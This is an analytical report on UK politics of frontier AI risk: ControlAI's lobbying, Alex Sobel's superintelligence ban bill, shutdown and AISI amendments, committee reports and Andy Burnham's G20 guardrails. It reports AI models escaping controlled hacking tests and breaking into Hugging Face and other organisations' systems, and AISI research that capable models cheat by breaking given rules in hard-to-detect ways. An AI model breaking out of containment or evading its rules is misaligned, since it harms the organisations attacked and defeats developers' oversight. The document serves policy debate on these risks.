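At the end of 2024, ControlAI began contacting parliamentarians it did not know and offering them a briefing on extinction risk. Staff then asked each one to sign a public statement, and later to speak or act in Parliament. About three full-time employees did this work in Britain. lgonza's *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach* reports that they held more than 160 meetings, including one with the prime minister's office, and that about half of the politicians who were not already supporters signed after a briefing. That rate probably overstates the briefings' effect, since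 people who agree to a meeting are likely to be more interested than those who ignore the email.

lgonza belongs to a group that some ControlAI staff founded, and acknowledges the conflict of interest. The number of signatures is easier to check than the conclusion that the campaign deserves more funding.

ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* says that Nobel laureates, scientists and AI executives want the world to treat the risk of extinction as a priority. It adds that specialised AI helps growth and public services, whereas superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security". It asks the government to keep its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful systems.

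The statement is much milder than ControlAI's own policy. It does not commit supporters to a ban, and it attributes the warning about extinction to other people. A Labour MP could sign it just to hold ministers to the manifesto. ControlAI has also had lawyers draft what it calls a "surgical" bill on frontier AI, which it gave to No 10 and offered to any MP willing to introduce it.

### Who signed the statement

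ControlAI had no supporters in Parliament when it began. *More Than 100 UK Lawmakers Back Call for Regulations on Advanced AI* (Friedman, 2025) reports that its supporters passed 100 in the week of 11 December 2025. By 5 May 2026 it had the support of 125 lawmakers, 93 at Westminster and 32 in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures.

ControlAI's website names 120 of its supporters, including 44 MPs and 44 peers. It does not give their parties, so the table groups the MPs by the party they stood for in 2024.

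| Party | MPs who signed | MPs elected in 2024 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour | 25 | 411 | 6% |
| SNP | 5 | 9 | 56% |
| Greens | 4 | 4 | 100% |
| Plaid Cymru | 4 | 4 | 100% |
| Conservative | 3 | 121 | 2% |
| Liberal Democrats | 1 | 72 | 1% |
| Reform UK | 0 | 5 | 0% |

The other two are from Northern Ireland, one from the SDLP and one from the Alliance Party. More than half of the MPs are Labour, but relative to party size, the campaign has done best among small parties that will not have to write the law. The Green signatures are clearer evidence of that party's view of frontier AI than anything Zack Polanski said about data centres. It is more surprising that only one Liberal Democrat MP, Wera Hobhouse, has signed, given what Davey demanded in September.

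Conservative peers were much more willing to sign than Conservative MPs. Peers do not face re-election and depend less on their leader for promotion. The most striking signatory is Camrose, who had told Holmes it was too soon to legislate. Now out of office, he wants explicit regulation of systems that pose existential risks, with off-switches and independent oversight, according to TechRepublic's *UK Politicians Push for Tougher AI Controls*.

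### A Labour argument about growth

In December 2025 a Labour supporter of the campaign argued in LabourList that Britain could not safely use AI for growth, as ministers wanted, without rules on the most advanced systems. The writer accepted that AI could raise productivity and improve public services, but said that leading companies were trying to build systems that could outperform people at most valuable work, and that developers did not know how to control such systems. The article called for a law that would make the pursuit of superintelligence illegal, with AISI as the regulator, but would not restrict specialised tools.

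This is a good reply to the claim that all AI regulation holds back growth, since a hospital's scan-reading software, for example, would not need a superintelligence. The argument is less convincing for office assistants and coding tools. These often run on frontier models, so strict rules on those models could slow some of the products that ministers are counting on. The article does not estimate the size of that slowdown, or how much growth safer development would bring.

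### Who resisted, and what the campaign had achieved by July 2026

Ministers were the most important opponents of binding rules. In December 2025 the government was still assuring MPs that existing rules were sufficient, according to Digital Watch's *UK lawmakers push for binding rules on advanced AI*. Andreessen Horowitz, an American investor in AI companies, was among those in the industry who told the Lords committee that focusing on extinction distracted from more immediate risks. The peers largely agreed, but also warned that AI companies might shape any new rules to suit themselves.

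Miotti criticised governments' "timid approach" and blamed lobbying, saying AI companies were pressing Britain and the United States to delay, according to CARE's *Parliamentarians call for AI regulation* (2025). Companies did have better access to ministers than he did. lgonza counted at least 530 AI-related ministerial meetings with the industry and its supporters between late 2024 and the end of 2025, compared with about one for ControlAI. The records do not show what companies asked for, and ministers would need to meet them even if they were preparing a law.

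The campaign got superintelligence discussed in Parliament, with two Lords debates by May 2026 and a further debate approved for MPs. It also helped Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, to draft an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which he proposed in March with the support of 11 Labour, Conservative and Plaid Cymru MPs. The amendment would have let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency that threatened lives, national security or critical infrastructure. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* describes this power as a last resort. It would be useful if a dangerous system were running in Britain, but it would not stop copies running abroad.

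Ministers moved further from a bill while ControlAI's list of signatories was growing. lgonza compares ControlAI with the Big Ask, a campaign for a climate law that Friends of the Earth launched in 2005. The Big Ask got its bill into the Queen's Speech after 18 months, about as long as ControlAI had been at work by May 2026. But the Big Ask had more than 100 allied organisations, some 200,000 people writing to their MPs, the signatures of 412 MPs, and a subject that voters already understood. ControlAI had the signatures of 25 Labour MPs. Defeating the government would take more than 80 Labour rebels, and signing a statement is much easier than voting against one's own party.

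## Three proposals of autumn 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had escaped from controlled tests of their hacking ability and broken into Hugging Face's systems. It later found that the models had also used exposed login details on other public services. Anthropic then reviewed its own tests and found that its models had broken into the systems of three organisations. According to Mondaq (2026), the details Anthropic released suggest that a misunderstanding with its testing partner had left the models connected to the internet, and that the models had not set out to escape. Meta reported similar incidents. All these incidents originated with the developers rather than with customers misusing a product. Politicians who had treated loss of control as a forecast now had real cases to debate.

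In autumn 2026, MPs and peers pressed for a ban on superintelligence, new emergency and testing powers in a cybersecurity bill, and an AI regulator.

### Alex Sobel's bill

Alex Sobel, the Labour MP for Leeds Central and Headingley, introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill on 8 September under the ten-minute rule. ControlAI, a group that had spent almost two years briefing parliamentarians on extinction risk, wrote the bill. The provisions below come from ControlAI's draft, which may differ in places from the version before MPs.

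The draft defines superintelligence as an AI system that can seriously damage Britain's security because it is able to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. The definition does not depend on how intelligent the system is, so one that outperformed every living mathematician would be legal if it posed no threat to those bodies.

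The draft also covers three kinds of "precursor", and treats each differently:

- **Resources** are things a developer needs and officials can count. The home secretary would have to put computing power on the list. Large suppliers would keep a register of their customers, and any supplier that suspected an offence would have to report it.
- **Skills** are abilities that suggest a system is getting close to superintelligence. The first four are breaking into computer networks, manipulating people into serious harm, acquiring money, and developing dangerous technology such as weapons. They count only if the system can exercise them without meaningful human direction. Developers would have to take precautions against improving them, for example by filtering training data.
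- **Accelerants** are research goals that would make superintelligence much more likely. The draft names one, automated AI research, and bans it outright, which would cover recursive self-improvement.

An individual who built a superintelligence, or recklessly risked building one, could go to prison for life. A company could be fined £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever was greater, and the court would normally order the destruction of the model. The same penalties would apply to automated AI research. Inspectors could enter a regulated company's premises and test its models without letting the company watch. The home secretary could order a developer to stop work when a model's skills were approaching a dangerous level, for up to six months at a time, even if the developer had broken no rule.

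The government would have to seek a treaty banning superintelligence worldwide and hold a ministerial meeting on the subject every six months. A minister who tried to persuade the United States or China and failed would still have complied with the law.

### Whether anyone could enforce the ban in time

On its own, the definition would be almost impossible to enforce before a superintelligence existed. No one can safely test whether a system could defeat the armed forces, and a prosecutor would have to prove beyond reasonable doubt what an unfinished system would be able to do. Waiting for the system to demonstrate its power would not help, because by then it would have defeated the authorities, including the police.

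The rules on precursors are meant to solve this problem. If a developer's work had materially improved one of the four skills, the court would presume a substantial risk of superintelligence. Prosecutors would then have to show that a reasonable developer would have been more careful. Work on these skills is much easier to investigate, because AISI already measures how well models can carry out cyberattacks, suppliers know how much computing power they sell, and a laboratory that automates its research leaves records.

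Officials could therefore act early, but the rules they enforced would cover much more than superintelligence. A model that gets better at writing software usually gets better at finding weaknesses in it, so almost any new frontier model might show a "material" improvement in hacking. Even some defensive work might be criminal. For example, a British firm might train an AI system to break into hospital networks by itself, to find flaws before criminals do. The firm would be deliberately improving a precursor skill, and under the draft its good intentions would be no defence. The ban would also bind the Crown, so the intelligence agencies would have no general exemption.

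The home secretary's regulations would determine how far the law went in practice. The draft requires the minister to publish the evidence behind the precautions, keep them proportionate, and review the reasoning at least every six months. Parliament often leaves technical limits to ministers, and would probably have to in a field that changes this quickly. But the Act would come into force three months after royal assent, leaving developers little time to learn which experiments could lead to a life sentence.

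Relying on tests could also lead an inspector to underestimate the most capable systems. AISI has studied what it calls cheating, in which a model pursues a task outside its instructions or breaks rules it has been given. Its research suggests that more capable models may cheat in ways that are harder to detect.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar dealt with timing differently in an American bill two weeks later. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), the bill defines superintelligence as a system that exceeds human cognitive ability, or that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. The first part is vaguer than Sobel's wording, because existing systems already exceed people at some tasks and fall short at others. The second resembles his but is harder to meet, since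 a system could threaten Britain without threatening the human race. Sanders and Casar would also pause all development of the most advanced systems until a new federal department had written safety rules. Officials would not have to judge whether a particular project was heading for superintelligence, but the pause would stop far more work, as the sponsors openly acknowledge. Sobel's precursor rules could have a similar effect in Britain if a home secretary interpreted them strictly.

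### The letter to Burnham and the government's refusal

More than 70 MPs and peers signed the letter of 11 September asking Burnham to back the bill. They also wanted him to use Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027 to build "a coalition of the willing" for a treaty. Among the signatories, Stan lists Labour's John McDonnell, the former Conservative minister Zac Goldsmith, the former Northern Ireland first minister Arlene Foster, and Robin Butler, who once ran the civil service. Fifteen of the signatories had been ministers.

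The 70 signatories include so many former ministers that the idea is hard to dismiss as a fringe cause. But they are only about one in twenty members of the two Houses, and signing a letter about superintelligence does not commit them to every clause on precursors.

On the day Sobel introduced the bill, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reported that ministers would not support it but were "exploring" narrower measures against risks to national security. They told the press that a ban was not the right approach.

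The obvious objection to a British ban is that it would not stop anyone in California or China. Under the draft, work carried out wholly abroad would not be an offence, so the ban would have covered OpenAI's July tests only if a substantial part of the work had taken place in Britain. The ban would matter more to Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London, though its owner could move the research.

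Sobel answers that the bill is a first step towards international rules. Writing in PoliticsHome, Sobel said it would "compel the government to reckon with the threats on our doorstep", and called for AI safety to be part of the G20 presidency. The bill has had some success in starting an argument. Soon afterwards Darren Jones, another Labour MP, wrote an open letter urging the United Nations to intervene in the "unsafe development of super intelligence", according to Mondaq, though that is not an endorsement of the bill's text.

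The bill has not become law. The Commons scheduled its second reading for Friday 13 November, but there is no sign that it made any progress that day, and it is very unlikely to advance without government support.

### A power to shut AI down

The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill was much more likely to pass because the government had introduced it. In March, Sobel had tried to add an emergency shutdown power to it in the Commons. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, proposed similar powers in the Lords.

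Clement-Jones's amendments would let a minister act only against a catastrophic risk, but the minister could close premises as well as switch off data centres and AI systems. He called this a "vital safety net" that could halt a "runaway system" before it damaged essential services (quoted in Kelly, 2026, *An AI kill switch 'only solves half the problem' with national security*).

The Cabinet Office rejected the idea, telling the BBC that Britain cannot "simply turn AI off" and that blocking domestic access would not stop people from developing or misusing a system elsewhere. The lawyers' Mondaq article agreed that such a switch could work only if countries jointly decided when and how to use it.

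This describes the power's limits well but is a weak reason for not having it. A system might need British computers to attack British targets quickly, and a minister would not need an international agreement to close a data centre in Scotland.

A better objection is that hospitals and banks may share a data centre with the system a minister wants to stop, so a shutdown ordered on a false alarm could itself cause a national emergency. Another is that ministers may already have some of this power, because the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 lets them make emergency regulations to protect life and essential services. But officials would have to write those regulations in the middle of a crisis. A specific power would let them work out beforehand whom to call, which services need a backup, and what evidence would justify the order, and that preparation might be more useful than the legal power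 itself.

Kelly's article adds that British firms need to rely less on foreign technology. A minister will hesitate to turn off a system if the country has no replacement.

### Statutory powers for AISI

Lord Tarassenko, an independent crossbencher, proposed amendments 12, 85 and 86 to give AISI statutory powers. According to Mondaq, he based his case partly on the July attack.

These amendments concern an earlier stage than the shutdown power. A minister who can turn off a system still needs to know it is dangerous, and AISI can examine a model before release only if the developer agrees. Labour can hardly object in principle, because Peter Kyle promised before the election to put AISI on a statutory footing and the government repeated that intention in January 2025.

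An Act could put AISI on a statutory footing, protecting it from closure, and still leave companies free to refuse its requests. To change the July situation, Parliament would have to give AISI the power to insist on seeing a model, and probably on seeing how the developer ran its own tests. A cybersecurity bill is also an awkward place for this, because it suits AISI's work on hacking better than its work on biological weapons.

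Another crossbencher, Lord Birt, wanted an Office for Cyber Resilience, a single regulator that could recommend extending the law beyond the bill's 12 sectors as new threats emerged. Lord Holmes, a Conservative, supported him. The government resisted a single regulator, although its own amendments would have given ministers more power over technology purchases. Holmes said the amendments could force companies to send contracts to the Cabinet Office for security clearance before signing.

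These changes had cross-party support, but the government could use its Commons majority to remove them. Its October plans for reporting AI incidents addressed some of the peers' concern without including their shutdown power. When Burnham promised on 30 November to pass the bill, he did not commit to the shutdown power or to new powers for AISI.

### The human rights committee's regulator

Two select committees then asked for a regulator, for different reasons. The first was the Joint Committee on Human Rights, which Sobel chairs. Six of its twelve members are Labour, three are Conservatives, two are Liberal Democrats and one is a crossbencher. The committee began its inquiry in July 2025, a year before the attack on Hugging Face, held ten evidence sessions and published its findings on 14 September.

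*Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), by the Joint Committee on Human Rights, is mostly about everyday harms. The committee heard about software that profiles prisoners in ways that fall hardest on Black and minority ethnic people, systems that mark workers for disciplinary action without good reason, and cameras that scan faces in public. It thought the law put too much responsibility on the organisations that use AI and let the companies that design it pass on the blame. A council that buys a faulty system often cannot examine how it works, and a person harmed by the system may never learn that AI was involved.

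The committee wants a dedicated AI bill with stricter duties for riskier systems. Every company in the supply chain would have to check for unacceptable risks to human rights, in proportion to its role. After consulting the public on the details, the government would ban some uses altogether, probably including subliminal manipulation and some kinds of biometric profiling. According to Legal Cheek's *MPs call for new AI law to protect human rights* (2026), high-risk systems might need approval before release or use. The committee also said that a "human in the loop" is not enough protection if that person lacks the information or independence to overrule the machine.

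A single independent body would oversee all this. ITPro's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law* reports that the body would monitor risks, write codes of practice, hear concerns from the public and impose sanctions.

This proposal is the fullest answer either committee gave to people like Ms Smith, the government's hypothetical job applicant rejected by a biased recruitment tool, because it puts duties on the developer as well as the employer. It is also the broadest proposal and would be the hardest to draft. A lawyer at Simmons & Simmons told ITPro that the choice was between a system closer to the EU's AI Act and further refinement of the present one. Conservatives who see the lack of such an Act as a benefit of Brexit are unlikely to want the first option, even though three Conservatives sit on the committee. The committee's members insisted that low-risk systems should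 face few duties and that the law should not put unjustified burdens on business.

The committee used the July attack as evidence. Mondaq's *What Should AI Regulation Look Like* summarises the committee's warning that AI systems can override instructions and spread harm before anyone notices. But approval before release would not have prevented that attack, because it took place during a test.

### "Guardrails for Growth"

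The Commons business committee started from the July incidents and worked far more quickly. On 13 October it heard from former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic who had left over safety. It put their evidence to OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind the same day, and then to AISI and officials, according to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). Four weeks later it had agreed a report. Seven of its eleven members are Labour, including the chair, Liam Byrne, two are Conservatives and two are Liberal Democrats.

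The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, begins with the economic case for AI. Its members shared Victoria Collins's view that adoption depends on trust, and thought recent incidents had damaged it. They calculated from OECD estimates that AI could make the economy up to £400 billion larger after ten years. Then they listed ten gaps in Britain's protection:

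1. No definition of unacceptable harms and risks.
2. No legal power to get access to models.
3. No independent verification of developers' safety claims.
4. Too little control over training, testing, containment and developers' internal use of their own models.
5. No compulsory safety assessment before release.
6. No duty to report incidents and near misses.
7. No power to stop unsafe development or use.
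8. Too few safeguards for releases that nobody can reverse, such as "open-weight" models, which anyone can download and run.
9. Unclear liability, and poor routes to compensation.
10. Too little protection for whistleblowers.

The fourth and seventh gaps are the most relevant to July. A rule that applied only when a product went on sale would have come too late, so the committee wants a regulator that can pause high-risk training and testing. The regulator could also delay or prohibit a release, suspend a service, and require outside checks on a developer's claims. A major change in a system's abilities or safeguards would lead to a new assessment.

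Companies told the MPs they would not release an unsafe model. But SCL, a society for technology lawyers, reports evidence that each company sets its own safety threshold and decides whether it has met that threshold. The Seoul commitments of 2024 allowed companies to do this.

Under the committee's proposal, ministers would decide how much risk society should accept, AISI would supply technical evidence, and the regulator would enforce the limits. Keeping AISI separate might preserve the trust that persuades companies to show it their models early. But if the regulator paused a company's training run on AISI's evidence, that company would probably still be more guarded with AISI next time. The regulator would also need staff who understood the evidence, and AISI already competes with the companies for such people.

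The power to pause training is also limited because most of the largest training runs happen in the United States, where a British regulator could not stop them. The regulator could keep a finished model out of Britain, which would give its developer some reason to cooperate but would not contain a system that escaped during training. The committee asked ministers to publish their objectives for the G20 presidency within three months, and said international talks must not delay domestic safeguards.

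The committee asked for an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next session of Parliament, but Mondaq does not expect a King's Speech before late 2027. A bill introduced then might not become law until 2028, and a general election is due by August 2029. Ministers could introduce the bill sooner if they accepted the committee's view that the public is exposed now.

By convention, the government was due to reply to the human rights committee by mid-November and has until mid-January 2027 to reply to the business committee. Burnham announced his proposed international guardrails twelve days after the second report. Like that report, they address incident reporting and independent checks, but he did not promise the bill that either committee wanted.

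### What each proposal would do

The human rights committee's proposal would protect a benefit claimant or a job applicant better than the others. The business committee's proposed regulator fits the July incidents most closely. Unlike Sobel's proposal, it would not require a definition of superintelligence in criminal law, though ministers would still have to decide which systems count as high-risk.

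| Proposal | What it would forbid | Who would enforce it | When it would apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sobel's bill | Superintelligence; automated AI research; failure to take precautions against dangerous skills | The home secretary, inspectors and the criminal courts | From research and training onwards |
| Clement-Jones's shutdown power | Continuing to run a system or data centre after an emergency order | A secretary of state | Once a catastrophic risk has appeared |
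| Tarassenko's AISI amendments | Nothing directly; they concern AISI's legal powers | AISI | Mainly during testing, if AISI kept its present role |
| Human rights committee | Uses incompatible with human rights; possibly unapproved release of high-risk systems | A single AI regulator | From design to use |
| Business committee | Training, testing, release or services that the regulator has halted as too risky | A new regulator, separate from AISI, within limits set by ministers | From training to use |

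## Andy Burnham's government and the dangers of frontier AI

Andy Burnham became prime minister on 20 July 2026, intending to deal with everyday domestic concerns. AI seemed "largely peripheral" to him then, according to a Financial Times article quoted in The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* Four months after taking office, he told MPs that AI might outrun people's ability to control it, and that he would use Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 to seek an international agreement.

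Burnham gave AI a little more than a peripheral place in his first decisions. He closed DSIT, but he also brought AISI into the Cabinet Office and let Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, attend Cabinet. Cavanaugh and Singer (2026), writing for the Carnegie think tank that week, expected him to struggle to balance domestic priorities against a worsening international situation.

Over the summer, ministers talked about AI mainly as an industry that Britain needed to build. Narayan said people were "right to be worried" about the technology, but his remedy was more British chips, data centres and companies, according to Eastern Eye's *Britain must shape AI future, not rely on others, says Kanishka Narayan*. After the July attack on Hugging Face, however, a parliamentary committee asked ministers in a letter published by UK Parliament whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient or whether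 they were considering new legal requirements.

### Differences among ministers

Louise Haigh, the first secretary and in effect Burnham's deputy, gave the government's strongest warning about AI of the early autumn at the TUC's September congress in Brighton. She spoke there after Burnham withdrew because his father had died. She told the unions there were "huge risks to our national security and society" without the right guardrails, and that ministers had a "solemn duty" to reduce them, according to LBC's *Haigh warns of ‘huge risk’ from AI*.

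Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, was calmer than Haigh. LBC reported that he wanted the government to be neither complacent nor "hyperbolic", and thought the public should have confidence in Britain's safeguards. Their views are compatible if the risk is large and AISI is managing it well. But unlike Reynolds, Haigh implied that some guardrails were still missing.

Later that month Burnham told the United Nations General Assembly that Britain could be an "honest broker" and help countries agree "a single set of global principles and standards" for frontier AI. He argued that Britain was close to the United States and the EU and worked with China, India and Brazil. He said governments must heed warnings from inside the industry about existential risk. But Britain could only broker a deal between countries that wanted one, and Donald Trump had rejected global controls a few hours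 earlier.

Hughes also reported that officials had told AI companies Britain expected "full visibility over new models", and that the companies faced the threat of legislation to ensure transparency. This was a bigger policy change than anything in the speech. Starmer's ministers had spent two years postponing a law, and now the government was using the prospect of one to pressure developers.

Narayan weakened the threat almost immediately. On 1 October, PoliticsHome's *There Is Too Much Westminster "Doomerism" About Artificial Intelligence, Says AI Minister* (2026) reported that he wanted a middle way between "boomerism" and "doomerism". At the Labour conference, where Burnham promised a "new global code", Narayan said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reported his claim that Britain had already in effect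 banned superintelligence.

His reasons were that Britain lacked the energy and data centres to build a superintelligence, and that its copyright law made it illegal to develop a frontier language model there.

The copyright argument is weak. John Buyers, a partner at the law firm CMS, said Narayan was "overstating the position under English law". A developer can lawfully train a model on material it owns or has licensed. If it uses other people's work without permission, the owners can sue, but it has probably not committed a crime. The law also does little about models trained abroad. Breese cites the case of the photo agency Getty Images, which dropped its claim that Stability AI had infringed copyright during training because Getty had no evidence that the training took place in Britain.

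The argument that a shortage of data centres protects Britain from superintelligence is odder still, because the government wants to triple data centre capacity by 2030, which would reduce that shortage.

Some of these differences came from speaking to different audiences. Haigh was addressing trade unionists worried about their jobs, while Narayan has kept what Politico's Andrew McDonald, quoted in The Week, called "good standing with the tech industry". The disagreement about legislation was more serious, because companies have less reason to fear a law if the AI minister says publicly that he sees no need for one.

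Narayan soon changed that position. He promised on 12 October to legislate "wherever necessary", though he was referring to the cybersecurity bill. In early December, when Times Radio asked him about human extinction, he said he was "incredibly worried about it" (LBC's *AI minister says he’s worried about risk of human extinction*).

### AISI's letter to the prime minister

On 29 November AISI's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, wrote to Burnham about the growing risks (*Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, 2026). He quoted the letter to the Liaison Committee the next day and asked AISI to publish it.

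The directors said they believed, though they remained "highly uncertain", that on the current course AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* also quotes them as saying, more firmly, that current safety techniques had "significant limitations" and that there was "no reliable evidence" these would be adequate for much more capable systems.

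The second statement is the better basis for policy because it describes what researchers know now, whereas the first is a guarded forecast. A minister who doubts the forecast still has to explain why companies should keep building more capable systems when nobody can show that the safeguards will work.

The forecast concerns recursive self-improvement. The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*, published the day after the directors wrote their letter, explains how this could happen. AI companies already use their models to write code, run experiments and, in some projects, propose ideas. A better model can do more of this work, which helps the company build the next model sooner. People still set the priorities and judge the results. Recursive self-improvement would begin if AI took over those tasks too.

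The primer identifies two dangers. Progress could become too fast for anyone to measure what new models can do and test the safeguards. Each generation of AI would also have more influence on the design of the next.

Inc. Russia, a business magazine, summarised the evidence in the letter. Anthropic's Claude models did most of the work on 26% of the company's research tasks in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The average OpenAI researcher was overseeing AI agents that did nearly six eight-hour days' worth of work every day, up from about half a day's worth at the start of the year. Anthropic had not yet recorded a case of AI developing a new model entirely by itself.

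Partial automation carries risks too. If AI produces more code and experiments than people can check, companies will have to use other AI systems to check them, and any mistakes those systems miss could affect the next model. Companies also use their strongest models internally for months before release, so governments may find out late what those models can do.

The directors acknowledged that much of the data came from the developers' own estimates. Progress could slow if companies run short of computing power or training data, or if AI remains poor at interpreting ambiguous results. So the letter is good evidence that AI is doing a rapidly growing share of AI research, but much weaker evidence about when people might lose control of the process.

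Burnham read the directors' caveat aloud and told MPs that it was not "all doom". But the Associated Press (2026) also quoted him as saying "we're at the tipping point", while No 10 wrote that the world was "approaching" one, which is closer to the directors' view.

### The attack on the Department for Work and Pensions

The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which pays state pensions and benefits, said on Saturday 28 November that it had taken services offline because of a cyberattack. It was working with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) to find the cause, according to the Cyprus Mail.

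Two days later Burnham told the Liaison Committee that the attack had been "enabled using AI tools". He said its speed and nature pointed to AI, and the government was treating it as AI-enabled while investigations continued, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. Investigators had not established who was responsible. Neither the press reports of his testimony nor No 10's announcement named the tools or explained whether AI had found the weakness, written the malicious code or run the attack.

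The attack therefore supports only part of Burnham's case. If criminals or a foreign state used AI to break into the department, that was misuse. In the attack on Hugging Face, AI agents had escaped their operators' control, but there is no public evidence that this happened in the attack on the department.

Burnham also said the NCSC had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. The reports came from public and private organisations, but he gave no breakdown. Some of the increase may have come from victims who were quicker to suspect AI. But AISI's tests suggest the threat is growing. ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* reported that the length of hacking task an AI model could complete by itself had been doubling every eight months. By February it was doubling in under five months, and the strongest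 models since then have improved faster still.

Burnham ordered an urgent investigation into the cause and asked the DWP for an expert-led review of the lessons for other departments. The Cabinet Secretary, Britain's most senior civil servant, will commission a rapid review of every department's cyber defences. Narayan advised the public to open a second bank account "to add a bit of resilience".

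### The guardrails and the Manchester Compact

Burnham asked other countries to agree on four guardrails:

1. AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and intervene.
2. Developers are open with governments and the public about the risks, and report incidents quickly.
3. Independent experts can check that developers are managing those risks.
4. AI serves the public, for example in science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

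The second and third would be the easiest to turn into law, and resemble duties that Peter Kyle proposed for Labour in November 2023. The first is a result that nobody yet knows how to guarantee. AISI's directors told Burnham that no known method fully ensures models act as their developers intend, according to HeadTopics' German news summary *KI-Watchdog warnt vor selbstentwickelnden Nachfolgern*. The fourth is too broad for an inspector to test. None of the four would give governments the power to stop a dangerous project.

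Burnham wants G20 leaders to adopt the guardrails in a "Manchester Compact" at their summit in Manchester on 27 and 28 November 2027. The G20 is a sensible place to try because the United States and China both belong to it. But its leaders' agreements are not normally legally binding, and Trump opposes global controls.

The summit's date is also a problem, as Burnham acknowledged when he told MPs the world could not wait until then. If AISI's directors are right about the pace of change, companies could automate much more of their research in the year before the summit. AISI will publish proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. According to Inc. Russia, these will be voluntary and will cover monitoring advanced models, managing risks and being open about automated research. Burnham also offered AISI's expertise to other countries.

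### What is binding, funded or only proposed

None of the measures Burnham announced on 30 November placed a legal duty on frontier AI developers. The table shows the position on 4 December.

| Measure | Status | Who is affected |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber Security and Resilience Bill | Binding once passed; still before Parliament | Essential services, data centres and managed IT providers |
| Budget money for AI testing and cyber defence | Funded: £500 million | AI testers, schools, hospitals and councils |
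| AI Cabinet committee | Announced, with Burnham as chair | Ministers and their departments |
| Reviews of the DWP attack and departments' defences | Ordered | Government departments |
| AISI's international standards | Promised before the Miami meeting | Developers, voluntarily |
| Four guardrails and the Manchester Compact | Proposed | G20 countries, and developers if those countries act |

The bill would require essential services to report serious attacks within 24 hours and would increase fines for poor security. It does not yet cover government services such as those of the Department for Work and Pensions. Downing Street promised an amendment, but it would only commit ministers to review whether to include them.

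The £500 million comes on top of £200 million from the last spending review. No 10 did not say how much of the new money would go to AISI, and most of it could easily go to protecting schools, hospitals and councils. AISI is already well funded by international standards. It receives about eight times the $10 million a year that its American counterpart gets, according to the Associated Press.

The Cabinet committee costs little and, with the prime minister as chair, could settle in one meeting which department would write a frontier AI bill.

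### Growth and safety

The government now aims for safety as well as growth. The new committee's job is to "unlock the opportunities of AI while managing it safely". Burnham accompanied his warning with promises about healthcare and jobs. The government also still has its Sovereign AI fund for British companies, which is separate from the Budget money.

Narayan has gone further and presented growth as a way to improve safety. Moments after saying he was worried about extinction, he argued that Britain could reduce the risks in the long term only "if you build this stuff here, shaped by our values". Otherwise, he said, Britain would remain beholden to foreign companies, as it was in the last wave of technology.

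He has a point about power, because Parliament can control a laboratory in London more easily than one in California. But Parliament has to pass a law first, and another successful laboratory could increase the competition that pushes companies to move too fast.

The two aims have not yet openly conflicted. They would if a developer refused to show AISI a model and threatened to take its investment elsewhere, because ministers would then have to decide how much growth to risk.

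### The criticism that Burnham was late

Tom Ough of UnHerd, quoted in The Week, wrote that it had taken the DWP attack and AISI's letter to get Burnham "truly exercised" about AI, and that the delay "reflects poorly on him". This is only partly fair, because Burnham had spoken about existential risk at the United Nations two months earlier and his officials were already pressing companies for access. He told the Liaison Committee it was "unbelievable" how quickly AI had become a major issue since July. But OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face attack in his first days in office, and AISI had been studying loss of control since 2023, so he had good reason to act sooner.

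A stronger criticism is that there is no domestic law. During the summer, *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, by oliritchie, urged Burnham to keep Labour's manifesto promise. It argued that the promise had relied heavily on hypothetical dangers in 2024, but that Anthropic's Mythos model had since made them real by finding thousands of unknown security flaws. After the November hearing, Stuart Harvey, who runs the data company Datactic, told ITPro that Britain should consider making transparency a condition of operating in the country.

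Even AI companies were asking for more than Burnham had proposed. On the day he spoke to MPs, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, urged American lawmakers to let their government halt the development of any model too powerful to contain easily, and to bar companies for 60 to 90 days from using their latest models to train successors. OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for "limits on how capable superintelligence becomes", according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*. Amodei had a commercial interest, since Anthropic had just delayed work on a new model by at least six weeks and a law would slow its rivals too. But his waiting period directly addresses recursive self-improvement, which Burnham's guardrails do not.

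The first of the government's three answers is that Britain already has a strong institute in AISI. When the former Labour minister Darren Jones called for a treaty in September, the Cabinet Office replied that AISI was the "best-funded, best-resourced" body of its kind, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. This is a good defence against the charge of doing nothing, but AISI's funding does not give it a right to see a model.

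The second explanation is that the problem is international, which is why Burnham rejected a British ban on superintelligence and is focusing on the G20. That does not explain the lack of narrower rules, because Britain could on its own require companies that sell models there to report incidents and accept independent checks.

The third is that ministers will legislate if they need to. Burnham has accepted that the existing approach may not always be enough as AI improves, according to the Cyprus Mail. He has not said what would show that it was no longer enough.

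## Does voluntary testing protect the public without a law?

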